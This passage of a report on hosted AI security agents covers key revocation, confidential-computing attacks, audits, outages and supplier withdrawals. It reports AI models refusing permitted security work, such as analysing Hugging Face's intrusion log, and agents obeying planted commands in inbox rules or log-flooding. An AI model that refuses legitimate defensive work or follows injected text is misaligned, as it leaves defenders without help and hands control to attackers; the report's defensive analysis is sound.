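| The provider | The provider's staff, or an intruder with their access | The customer can only ask the provider to do it |
| The customer, in a key service run by the provider's cloud company | The cloud company, if it bypassed its own controls | The cloud company's key service refuses new requests |
| The customer, on a device outside that cloud | Nobody, for data keys that are still locked | The device refuses new requests, whatever the cloud company wants |

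Revoking a key has limits in all three arrangements. Software often keeps unlocked data keys in memory for a while, so access may continue until it discards them. Revocation cannot take back prompts that have already reached the model company, or a note in the agent's memory. It also leaves the provider's Microsoft 365 permissions in place, so the provider could collect the clerk's records again until the customer withdraws consent. Revocation also stops the agent from reading the data the key protects, and a fault in the customer's own key device would do the same.

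A bigger weakness is that the agent legitimately requests data keys all day. An intruder who controls the provider's software can make the same requests, and the key service has no basis for refusing them.

### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing addresses this by releasing the key only to a particular program on protected hardware. Suppose the provider runs the part of the agent that reads the clerk's records in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt that memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the hypervisor and the server's operating system never hold the encryption keys.

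As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a short code derived from the software being loaded. Changing one character of that software gives a completely different code. The customer's key service then requests a signed report, called an attestation, and includes a random number so that nobody can answer with an old report. The processor returns the attestation, which contains the measurement and the random number. Its signature traces back to the chip maker.

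The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of software builds the customer has approved. If both checks pass, it sends the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can open. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, points out that the customer can repeat the check later.

A large language model also needs GPUs. In Nvidia's confidential mode, the GPU produces its own signed report, and the hardware encrypts the link between processor and GPU, as well as any links between GPUs on the same server. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of such servers, combines the evidence from processor and GPU in one report. Every machine that reads the records needs this protection. If the agent sends the clerk's login history in a prompt to a model company with unprotected servers, the history becomes readable there.

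A matching measurement shows which program is running, but the program may still be harmful. One that forwarded every record to a stranger would pass the check, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved build. An agent with no malicious code can also pass and then follow an instruction hidden in an inbox rule. Each new version needs approval too, and providers change detection rules so often that they would probably load them as data, which the measurement doesn't cover.

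The customer also has to keep trusting several companies. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about AI models, assumes that Intel's processor, its TDX firmware and Nvidia's GPU all work correctly. It does not address denial of service, since whoever runs the server can switch it off. The customer must also still trust whoever wrote the agent.

In principle, the customer no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or the provider's own staff. The provider's staff may be the more important group. A security vendor that rents its servers from Amazon has no physical access to them, so its employees cannot easily bypass the hardware protections, provided the approved build contains no remote login.

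### Cheap attacks on server memory

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a series of attacks on these protected areas, which it calls critical to cloud computing. The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. They work because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who watches the traffic can see when a value repeats and match encrypted values to known ones.

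Intel's earlier version for PCs resisted this kind of attack but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up some of its guarantees to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

| Attack | Equipment | Systems affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Interposer for under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory | Redirected memory addresses to reach protected data |
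| WireTap, 2025 | Interposer and second-hand equipment, about $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Extracted the key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Similar equipment, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Extracted Intel's attestation key and secrets from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Interposer with $159 of parts | The same three technologies with DDR5 | Took control of protected memory and forged attestations on TDX |

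The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work, and the price for WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

TEE.fail matters most for a hosted AI agent. With Intel's key, the researchers could sign reports for software running without protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer's key service could therefore have approved a server where the operator could read everything.

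The DDRop attack makes a server's memory silently ignore some writes, so the processor keeps reading old data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack device takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, while earlier DDR5 attacks had to slow the memory down. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited than on Intel.

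The chip makers consider all of these attacks outside the protection they promised. Intel declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as official vulnerabilities, and took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail. Intel recommended a stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode blocks only some of DDRop's effects and still lets attackers forge the attestation of virtual machines they control. Preventing the 2025 attacks entirely would require new encryption hardware, which Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers unrealistic for now.

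An attacker needs control of the server's software and physical access to the server at least once. This rules out remote intruders like the one in the ConnectWise case, but not data-centre technicians, people who handle the hardware in transit, or authorities who can compel access. Few firms with 80 employees are targets for such attackers.

Guards at Amazon's data centre can't prevent forged attestations, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and present the server as one of the provider's machines. The customer therefore has to check which organisation owns the chip that signed the attestation report.

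Sakurai's scheme does this with the unique identifier in each processor. The cloud company signs a certificate for every chip it owns, and the customer's key service rejects reports from any other chip. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for registered cloud companies.

These schemes make the customer depend on the cloud company again, to list its chips honestly and to guard them. Chuang and colleagues advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". Confidential computing can still keep out the security vendor's staff and remote intruders, but in 2026 it can't replace trust in the data center's owner.

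### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks in 2026 did not require physical access to the server. Most let a malicious cloud operator access virtual machines on AMD processors, which SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent.

In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that misdirects data inside the processor as the server starts. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (*FABRICKED*, 2026) used it to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and to forge attestations. A separate attack with a similar effect, Mior, followed in November. While a server starts, a security processor on the AMD chip fills in a table that records who owns each piece of memory. The Mior team redirected those writes to a graphics card they controlled, so the start-up finished without errors but left part of the real table empty.

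According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of a harmless one. The tests used a single AMD chip. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the server), which a cloud company has.

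Chipmakers can often fix such flaws. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD released its main updates for StackWarp, another attack on SEV-SNP, months before researchers described it in January 2026. For Mior, AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December, after the attack was public. In the meantime, a customer might have to go without its agent if its key service rejects outdated servers, and is exposed to the attack if the service accepts them.

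A report that the firmware is up to date may not be reliable either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the root secret behind the attestation key on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. Anyone who has that secret could sign false reports.

In July, researchers showed that even with a true attestation report, an attacker can get a customer to verify a genuine protected server and then encrypt data for a different one. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, they tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected the system that Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

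Confidential computing still removes some easy routes to the data, which helps a company mainly worried about a dishonest analyst or a stolen credential at its provider. A ministry shouldn't rely on it for protection from the cloud company itself, or from a foreign court that can give the company orders.

### Approvals, logs and public builds

Some checks need no special hardware. Several cloud companies let customers approve or refuse staff access to their records. An engineer must state a reason and a time limit, and gets in only if the customer agrees. This stops casual browsing, but it doesn't cover the agent, which reads records all day without needing approval. Providers also commonly make exceptions for emergencies and legal orders. And the customer may be unable to judge a request. If an engineer asks to see the clerk's records "to investigate a parsing error", a firm with no security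 staff will probably say yes.

A log of who opened what is useful only if the provider cannot rewrite it. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If the provider sends the customer the latest code every hour and somebody later alters entry 412 of 900, every code after that entry changes, and the last one no longer matches the customer's copy. The provider could still leave out an entry from the start, so the logging should happen in a component that its staff can't bypass, such as the key service.

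An intact log can also be misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the audit log appears legitimate because the agent did take the recorded actions. To notice the misuse, someone has to compare the log with the cases the agent was supposed to be working on.

Public logs of software builds work well with attestation. The provider publishes the measurement of every build in a log that anyone can copy and nobody can edit without being noticed, and the customer's key service releases keys only to builds in the log. A provider that wanted to spy on one customer with a special version would have to publish that version's measurement. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same result, outsiders can check what each build does. Few security vendors would want to publish all their detection code, since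 attackers would read it, but they could publish the small part that handles keys and sends data out.

Small firms can use a cheaper method, which is to plant a fake password in their telemetry for an account that nobody uses. If someone tries to log in with it, the data has leaked somewhere. The absence of login attempts proves little, because a careful thief may never try the password.

### Masking the clerk's record

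A customer doesn't need to verify how a provider treats data the provider never receives. Software on the customer's side can remove or replace sensitive fields before the telemetry leaves the customer's systems. For the payroll clerk's stolen session, the software might make the following changes.

| Field | Original | What the provider receives | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
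| User | The clerk's name and email address | user-8f21, the same code every time | See that the account belongs to payroll |
| Network address of the login | 203.0.113.57 | 203.0.113.x | Match one attacker across customers |
| Time | 02:14 | 02:14 | Nothing |
| New inbox rule | Hides mail from the firm's bank | Hides mail from one outside sender | See that the sender is a bank |

The agent can still detect a login at an odd hour followed by a new rule that hides mail, which may be enough to raise an alert. It can ask to end user-8f21's sessions, and the customer's gate can look up the real name.

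Shortening the address does the most damage. In the earlier example, the same address at five of 500 customers was strong evidence of a campaign. The shortened address covers 256 possible addresses. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing at a given customer on a given day, about 23% of customers (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.23), or 113 of the 500, will see at least one of them by chance. Five sightings are therefore no longer evidence of a campaign, and the provider loses the advantage of pooled telemetry.

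Replacing the full address with a code doesn't solve this neatly. The provider can match codes from different customers only if they all use the same secret to make them. But anyone who learns that secret can reverse the codes by computing the code for every address, since there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of this type.

A better compromise is for the provider to send customers a list of known hostile addresses, so that their software can check for them before masking the data. This catches attackers the provider already knows about, but the provider will be slower to discover new ones. The customer's software can also replace the details with labels such as "payroll" or "sender is our bank".

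Masking works only if the customer controls log collection. A provider with standing permission to read audit logs directly from Microsoft 365 can see the clerk's name in them. Many small firms have given that permission so they don't have to run any software of their own.

### What auditors test

Most buyers rely on audits and certificates. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm describes a provider's security controls and gives an opinion on them. For the more demanding type of report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the provider has a proper system for managing security risks. Both help expose failures such as never removing former employees' accounts, which a small customer could not afford to check for itself. A contract may also give the customer the right to send in its own auditors.

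Auditors usually test samples. Suppose a provider granted staff access to customer data 2,000 times in a year, and 20 of those grants were improper. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 78% chance of finding none of the improper ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check about 280.

The audit's scope matters even more, and the provider has a large say in it. A report can leave out the cloud company and the model company and refer readers to those companies' own audits. An audit limited to production systems could have missed the accounts without two-factor authentication in ConnectWise's test environment. Checking standard controls also gives little evidence of whether planted text can mislead an AI agent, or whether the agent's memory carries details from one customer to another.

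Specialist reviews go deeper but also have gaps. Google's review of Intel TDX 1.5 left out one component because it was not ready and another because its source code was unavailable. It also excluded attacks based on observing which parts of memory a virtual machine uses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research on one such attack, in which a malicious cloud operator infers sensitive data from memory use. Intel says developers can prevent this by writing their software carefully, so a buyer would have to ask whether the agent's developers did.

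### Attestation on sale in late 2026

As of late 2026, no major security vendor appears to offer customers an attestation of its own hosted agent. The closest product comes from CrowdStrike and the data security company Fortanix. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Fortanix would run customers' AI workloads in protected memory while CrowdStrike watches for attacks around them. Fortanix (2026) advertises attestation and secure key release for such workloads. The arrangement protects AI systems that the customer runs, but it doesn't show that CrowdStrike's own agents handle the customer's telemetry in protected memory. A buyer could easily confuse the two.

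CrowdStrike is also working with Nvidia on models that customers can run locally, which would keep some sensitive data away from a model company without requiring attestation. WhatsApp uses attestation for a mass-market AI service, so the technology is mature enough for a security vendor to try.

A vendor could test whether customers can rely on attestation by putting fake customer records in an attested copy of its agent and paying testers to try to read them. One team would get a vendor administrator's credentials, another would control the hypervisor, and a third would control the hypervisor and have an hour of physical access to the server. If only the third team succeeded, attestation would be good protection against the vendor's staff and remote intruders. If the first team succeeded, attestation would be worth very little. The vendor should repeat the test after each new attack is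 published and report how many days its servers stayed vulnerable.

Customers' own checks need testing too. With their consent, the vendor could offer 100 customers an agent build whose measurement is not on their approved list, and count how many of their key services release the key anyway. Many firms would probably let the vendor run their key service, which would allow an intruder at the vendor to approve a malicious build.

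## Coping when the service fails or is withdrawn

A security service can stop working without anyone attacking it. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. During a cloud outage in October 2025, a managed security provider had trouble with Microsoft's monitoring tools for more than eight hours. Suppliers also cut customers off deliberately, as Microsoft did to an Indian oil refiner in July 2025. A customer has to prepare differently for each kind of loss.

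| What goes wrong | How long it tends to last | What helps | What helps little |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update | Minutes or hours to withdraw, days to repair | Staged release, slower updates on critical machines, staff who can repair a machine by hand | Exported data |
| An outage at the provider or its cloud | Hours | Sensors that work offline, manual procedures, a second provider in another cloud | Slower updates |
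| A deliberate withdrawal | Days, or for good | Exported data, portable detection rules, a rehearsed move to another supplier | Waiting |

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike updates its endpoint sensor by releasing new versions of the program and by sending out small data files that tell the program which new behaviour to look for. Version 7.11, released in February 2024, could check for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of these checks listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

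The mismatch did no harm for almost five months. The tests and the first detection rules all had a wildcard in the 21st position, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look that item up. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific value there. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the file because it was also written to expect 21 items from the sensors. The sensors had a list of only 20, so when they tried to read the 21st, they read past the end of the list in memory. An ordinary program with this error usually crashes alone, but CrowdStrike's ran inside the kernel, so Windows crashed with it. A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

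CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that these precautions did not cover the data files. The faulty file went out at 04:09 UTC to every Windows machine that was online with sensor version 7.11 or later. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, and machines that stayed offline during that time were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

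Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file did not repair the machines it had crashed. The sensor loads early in the start-up process, so an affected machine could crash again before it downloaded a correction. According to GeekWire, technicians had to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that this had to be done by hand unless the organisation could automate it. At 15 minutes each, 20,000 machines would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for 50 technicians. If a disk is encrypted, the technician may also need a recovery key, and the server that stores the keys may have crashed too. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99%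 by 29 July.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them, with estimated losses of $1.9 billion for healthcare companies, $1.1 billion for banks and about $860 million for the six airlines. Parametrix sells outage insurance and published the estimate only five days after the outage, so the total is rough. It also omits smaller firms and companies outside the US. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of the losses, and Gorelick (2024) reports that two other insurance-industry firms also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. Insurance claims therefore understate this kind of loss, as will any study that uses them to judge whether hosting is worthwhile.

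The faulty file contained ordinary detection rules, which CrowdStrike distinguishes from the AI on its sensors. But a vendor can change an AI agent's instructions or model just as quickly, and should release those changes in stages too.

### Staged release and changes to Windows

CrowdStrike now sends each data file to a small group of machines first and widens the release if they stay healthy. If the first group had contained 1% of machines and nothing had gone further for two hours, the July file, withdrawn after 78 minutes, would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would also wait two hours for a rule against a new attack, which is a long time if attackers are already using it.

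CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can now schedule slower updates for critical machines than for laptops, or lock a machine to one version of the content. A hospital might sensibly delay updates to its pharmacy server by a day, but a server locked for months would miss much of the protection the hospital is paying for. The report adds that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and put itself into a safe mode without human help.

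Microsoft (2025) also says that it brought security vendors and government officials together in September 2024 to discuss resilience, and that it has since worked with vendors on changes to Windows. TechRadar's *Microsoft wants to avoid another disastrous global outage* describes new Windows recovery features, including Quick Machine Recovery, which is meant to repair machines that cannot start.

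The most ambitious plan would move security software out of the kernel, so that a faulty sensor would be less likely to crash Windows. This would also weaken protection. Specialists quoted by Channel Dive explain that software in the kernel can stop a malicious program before it does anything, while software outside the kernel detects the program only after it has started and is easier for malware to disable. CrowdStrike maintains that it still needs kernel access. When Channel Dive reported on the project, it was at an early stage with no public timetable, and one participant expected some security software to stay in the kernel.

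### Cloud outages in 2025 and 2026

Amazon's cloud had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to an automated system in Northern Virginia that left an empty address record for a widely used database. Machines already running kept running, but at various times over the next 14 hours customers had trouble starting new machines, signing in to the management console and obtaining temporary security tokens. For almost three hours, they also could not open support cases.

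Defenders need these functions in an emergency. A hosted agent might have been able to read logs it already held but not to obtain the temporary credential it needed to enter a customer's cloud account. For about an hour and a half, some customers in every Amazon region also could not query Redshift, a data-analysis service, because it looked up users' groups in Northern Virginia. Akamai, a competitor of Amazon's, points out that written emergency procedures also relied on Amazon interfaces that were down.

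Nine days later, a fault in the network that delivers many of Microsoft's services lasted more than eight hours. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* lists Microsoft's AI security assistant among the affected products, along with parts of its login service and the threat intelligence in Sentinel, its log-monitoring product. Pingoru's *Cyderes incident* (2025) reproduces status updates from Cyderes, a managed security provider that kept receiving alerts while the fault affected its access to Sentinel and Microsoft's portal. A provider in that position may know that something has happened at a customer but be unable to investigate it.

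Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had two large outages soon afterwards. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the first, on 18 November, lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. ThousandEyes explains that the November outage began when a file for detecting bots doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. As at CrowdStrike, a data file for a security feature disabled the systems that the feature was supposed to protect.

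InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange* (2026) describes Cloudflare's response as a plan for controlled rollouts, better handling of failures and faster emergency procedures. During that work, another Cloudflare outage on 20 February 2026 cut off some customers who use their own internet addresses. Later that year, Cloudflare said it had completed the work that would have prevented the two outages of 2025. None of these companies' accounts shows whether intruders exploited the gaps.

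### What keeps working offline

An endpoint sensor can be useful without a constant connection. CrowdStrike's sensor stores its detection models and latest data files on the machine, so it can continue to block attacks it recognises when offline. Until the connection returns, it cannot receive new rules or commands, and the provider does not see its alerts.

A hosted AI agent stops investigating as soon as it loses access to its model or its data. The payroll clerk's stolen session is a particularly bad case, because the attacker is in Microsoft 365, where no sensor on the clerk's laptop will detect them. Microsoft still logs the foreign login and the new inbox rule, but nobody reads those logs while the agent is down.

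A partial failure can be harder to notice than a complete one. If the model company's service is down but log collection still works, the customer's screen may look normal while unread cases pile up. To detect this, the provider could send a harmless test alert through the whole system every five minutes, and a separate service could text the customer if no verdict comes back.

### Microsoft's withdrawals in 2025

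Nayara Energy, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, accounts for about 8% of India's refining capacity. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. According to ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025), Microsoft suspended the company's services on 28 July and restored them, including email and Teams, on 30 July, shortly before a hearing at the Delhi High Court.

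Nayara said Microsoft acted without notice and blocked access to Nayara's own data despite fully paid licences, and that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to enforce European sanctions. Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was talking to the EU about continuity of service. Nayara describes the court case as settled in its favour, but Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that the court let Nayara withdraw its petition and left it free to return to court, so the case did not decide whether Microsoft was entitled to cut Nayara off.

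Microsoft's second withdrawal followed a report in *The Guardian* on 6 August 2025 that an Israeli military unit, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He said Microsoft had reviewed its own business records without opening the customer's data, and that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. An extract from *The Guardian* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says that the unit appeared to have moved the data within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon instead. The Israeli military did not comment.

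A customer that gets its login system, logs and security agent from Microsoft could lose all three together, although neither case involved a security service. The military unit had seven weeks between the first report and the cut-off, and used them. The sanctions gave Nayara some warning too, but it says it got no notice from Microsoft. A court can restore a service, but the customer has to manage without it until the hearing.

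### The US government's ban on Anthropic

A government can also force customers to stop using a supplier that is willing to keep serving them. The US Commerce Department did this with Kaspersky in 2024, and users had about three months before updates stopped. In 2026 the US government took action against Anthropic, which would not let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

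On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider. The government argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions, and that it could not trust Anthropic to keep its models reliable. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to block particular operations, that Claude was not safe enough for the two excluded uses, and that it would help the department switch.

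Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the model was running in a national security system. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant because the law covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic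 trains the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

The appeals court's view of dependence seems more useful to a buyer, whatever one thinks of the government's conduct. A well-meaning supplier can still change a product in a way that stops a customer's work. This risk is greater with most hosted agents than with the government's version of Claude, because the model's maker or a cloud partner runs them and can change or stop them at any time.

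The ruling lets the Defense Department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but does not ban Claude across the federal government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses too. A managed security provider whose agent calls Claude may therefore have to use a different model for some defence contractors, and those customers may not know which model the agent uses now. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon planned to finish its own switch by 30 September, seven months after the order.

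### A model company's rules

A security agent can become less capable even when the service is still available. Model companies restrict help with hacking because a request to analyse an attack can look just like a request to carry one out. They may refuse certain requests, pass them to a weaker model, or reserve their strongest models for vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

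Rerouting is the hardest of these to notice because the agent still gets an answer. The provider should record which model answered each request and tell the customer when it was not the usual one. An intruder might also exploit the rules by filling a log with obvious attack commands. A strict model could then refuse to read the log, and the agent might drop the case.

In the clearest documented case of harm to defenders, commercial models refused to analyse the log of a real intrusion for Hugging Face, which then switched to an open-weight model. In a milder case outside security, Claude refused some prompts in 2025 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.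 Two cases are too few to show how often such refusals happen, but they suggest that a security provider should arrange suitable access before an incident and test it with real attack logs.

A new model version can also change the agent's judgment. In Shah's tests, even two Claude models differed in how often they obeyed planted commands. Before switching, a provider could replay 300 past intrusions that the old version caught. If the new version catches them all, the provider can be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar cases. The provider should also replay harmless alerts, since a version that suspends every user would also catch every intrusion.

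### Failing open or closed

When a security check is unavailable, a system can fail open, carrying on without the check, or fail closed, blocking the activity until the check returns. Using the same setting across the whole company would be a mistake.

Suppose a security agent that checks logins for risk goes offline. Blocking all logins would cost the firm $4,000 an hour in lost work. Allowing them without the check, known as failing open, would carry a 1-in-20,000 chance each hour of an intrusion that costs $500,000. That is an expected cost of $25 an hour, so failing open is clearly better. Pausing changes to employees' bank details might cost only $10 an hour. If allowing those changes unchecked carries the same chance and loss, the firm should pause them.

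An attacker who can cause the outage is much more likely to attack during it, which changes the calculation. For logins in this example, failing closed becomes better once the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 125 per hour.

| Function | When the service is lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint sensor | Open, with the last rules that worked | The machine keeps some protection |
| Ordinary logins | Open, but still with a second login step | Staff can work |
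| Administrators' logins | Closed, except for a sealed emergency account | Few people need them, and misuse does great damage |
| Bot filter on a public website | Open, unless an attack is under way | A crash of the filter should not take down the site |
| Policy gate for the agent | Closed to the agent, while people act by hand | The gate holds broad permissions |
| Changes to bank details | Closed | A day's delay is cheap |

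### A second provider and a way out

A second provider can take over during an outage if it does not depend on the same things as the first. If two providers are each down for eight hours a year at random times, both will be down together for about 26 seconds a year on average. If both rent from the same Amazon region and a fault there causes all their outages, they will be down together for the full eight hours. The customer therefore has to ask each provider where its agent runs, which model it uses, and what it needs to log in.

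Using two providers at once gives intruders two companies to attack. It is cheaper and safer to sign a contract with the second provider, prepare its roles and permissions, and leave them disabled until the customer needs them. The customer must be able to enable them without the first provider's help.

A provider that takes over with no history will struggle to recognise what is normal, so the customer should keep its own copy of recent logs, past cases, the list of protected systems and any detection rules it is entitled to export. Rules in an open format such as Sigma can be moved between many products, but a rule that refers to one vendor's own risk score will not work elsewhere. The only reliable way to check a moved rule is to run the old and new versions on the same month of logs and compare the alerts.

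In a planned exit, the customer should start the new service before the old one stops. Once the new service detects simulated attacks, the customer withdraws the old provider's permissions, removes its sensors and looks for any credentials it left behind. Running both services for a month doubles that month's fees, but a gap in monitoring would be much worse. A sudden cut-off allows no overlap, so the exported data and the disabled permissions matter much more.

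### A day without the agent

Suppose the hosted agent at a firm with 80 employees fails at 08:00 on payday and returns at 16:20. Microsoft 365 works all day, and an attacker steals the payroll clerk's session at 10:00.

| Time | With no plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | Nobody knows the agent is down | A text message tells the IT manager that the test alert has failed |
| 08:30 | Work continues as usual | The manager pauses changes to bank details and starts a script that lists foreign logins and new inbox rules every half hour |
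| 10:00 | The attacker hides the bank's replies | The attacker hides the bank's replies |
| 10:30 | The attacker reads the payroll emails | The manager sees the new rule, phones the clerk, resets the password and ends the sessions |
| 13:00 | The attacker sends the payroll office new bank details for six employees | The attacker has lost access |
| 15:00 | The firm pays six salaries to the attacker | The firm pays its employees |

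When the service returns, a provider that receives 10,000 alerts a day would have about 3,500 waiting. If the agent can handle 12,500 a day and starts with the oldest, it reaches the clerk's alert at about 18:00, three hours after the payment. Clearing the whole backlog takes about 33 hours because new alerts keep arriving. The agent should therefore start with the most dangerous alerts instead of the oldest. Amazon had a similar problem in October 2025, when a backlog overwhelmed one of its recovering systems and engineers had to limit incoming work.

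The plan has weak points. If the agent failed at midnight, the manager might sleep through the text message, and only the pause on bank details would protect the firm, if it started automatically. If Microsoft 365 were down as well, the manager could not end the sessions and would have to phone the bank. A firm with nobody who can write the script should ask its provider for one in advance and keep it somewhere it can still be opened during a provider outage.

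### What drills would show

A firm can rehearse for an outage during an attack by disabling the agent without warning and simulating the theft of a session. It should run the drill once during working hours and once at night, and record how long people take to notice the outage and to contain the intruder. The drill should also block the provider's website and support line, because a procedure that begins with "log in to the provider's portal" would otherwise appear to work.

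To rehearse for a faulty update, technicians could make five spare laptops unable to start, then time how long it takes to repair them without using the company's main servers. If each repair takes 40 minutes, a firm with 80 machines would need about 53 hours of work to fix them all, and it can decide in advance whose machines to repair first.

Exit is the most expensive to rehearse. The firm would give its second provider a month of logs containing ten known attacks, enable the disabled permissions for a few test accounts, and count how many attacks the provider finds and how many days it needs. A provider that finds nine within two days would be a workable alternative. If it finds three, or cannot read the exported logs, the firm is much more dependent on its current provider than it would appear from the contract.

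## What contracts and law require of providers

A security provider can prevent some losses that its customers cannot, such as those from an untested update or a stolen application credential. If the provider has to pay for those losses, it has a financial reason to prevent them. Contracts and regulation could both make providers pay, but people disagree about whether they do.

The law firm Mayer Brown is optimistic in its guide *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) that thoughtful terms can allocate responsibility, set security baselines and create transparency. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive, was more doubtful in 2024. He told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages, so a customer that wins in court may have only a nominal victory. Others think the rules mostly produce paperwork. Miller, in *Cyber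 security*, complains that most British businesses check their suppliers with one questionnaire a year.

### Why a refund cannot motivate both sides

The provider and the customer both affect the chance of a breach. The customer can remove old accounts, and the provider can have a skilled analyst re-examine cases that its agent has closed. Neither can easily see how much the other is doing, and each is tempted to do less when the other bears part of the loss. Economists call this double moral hazard.

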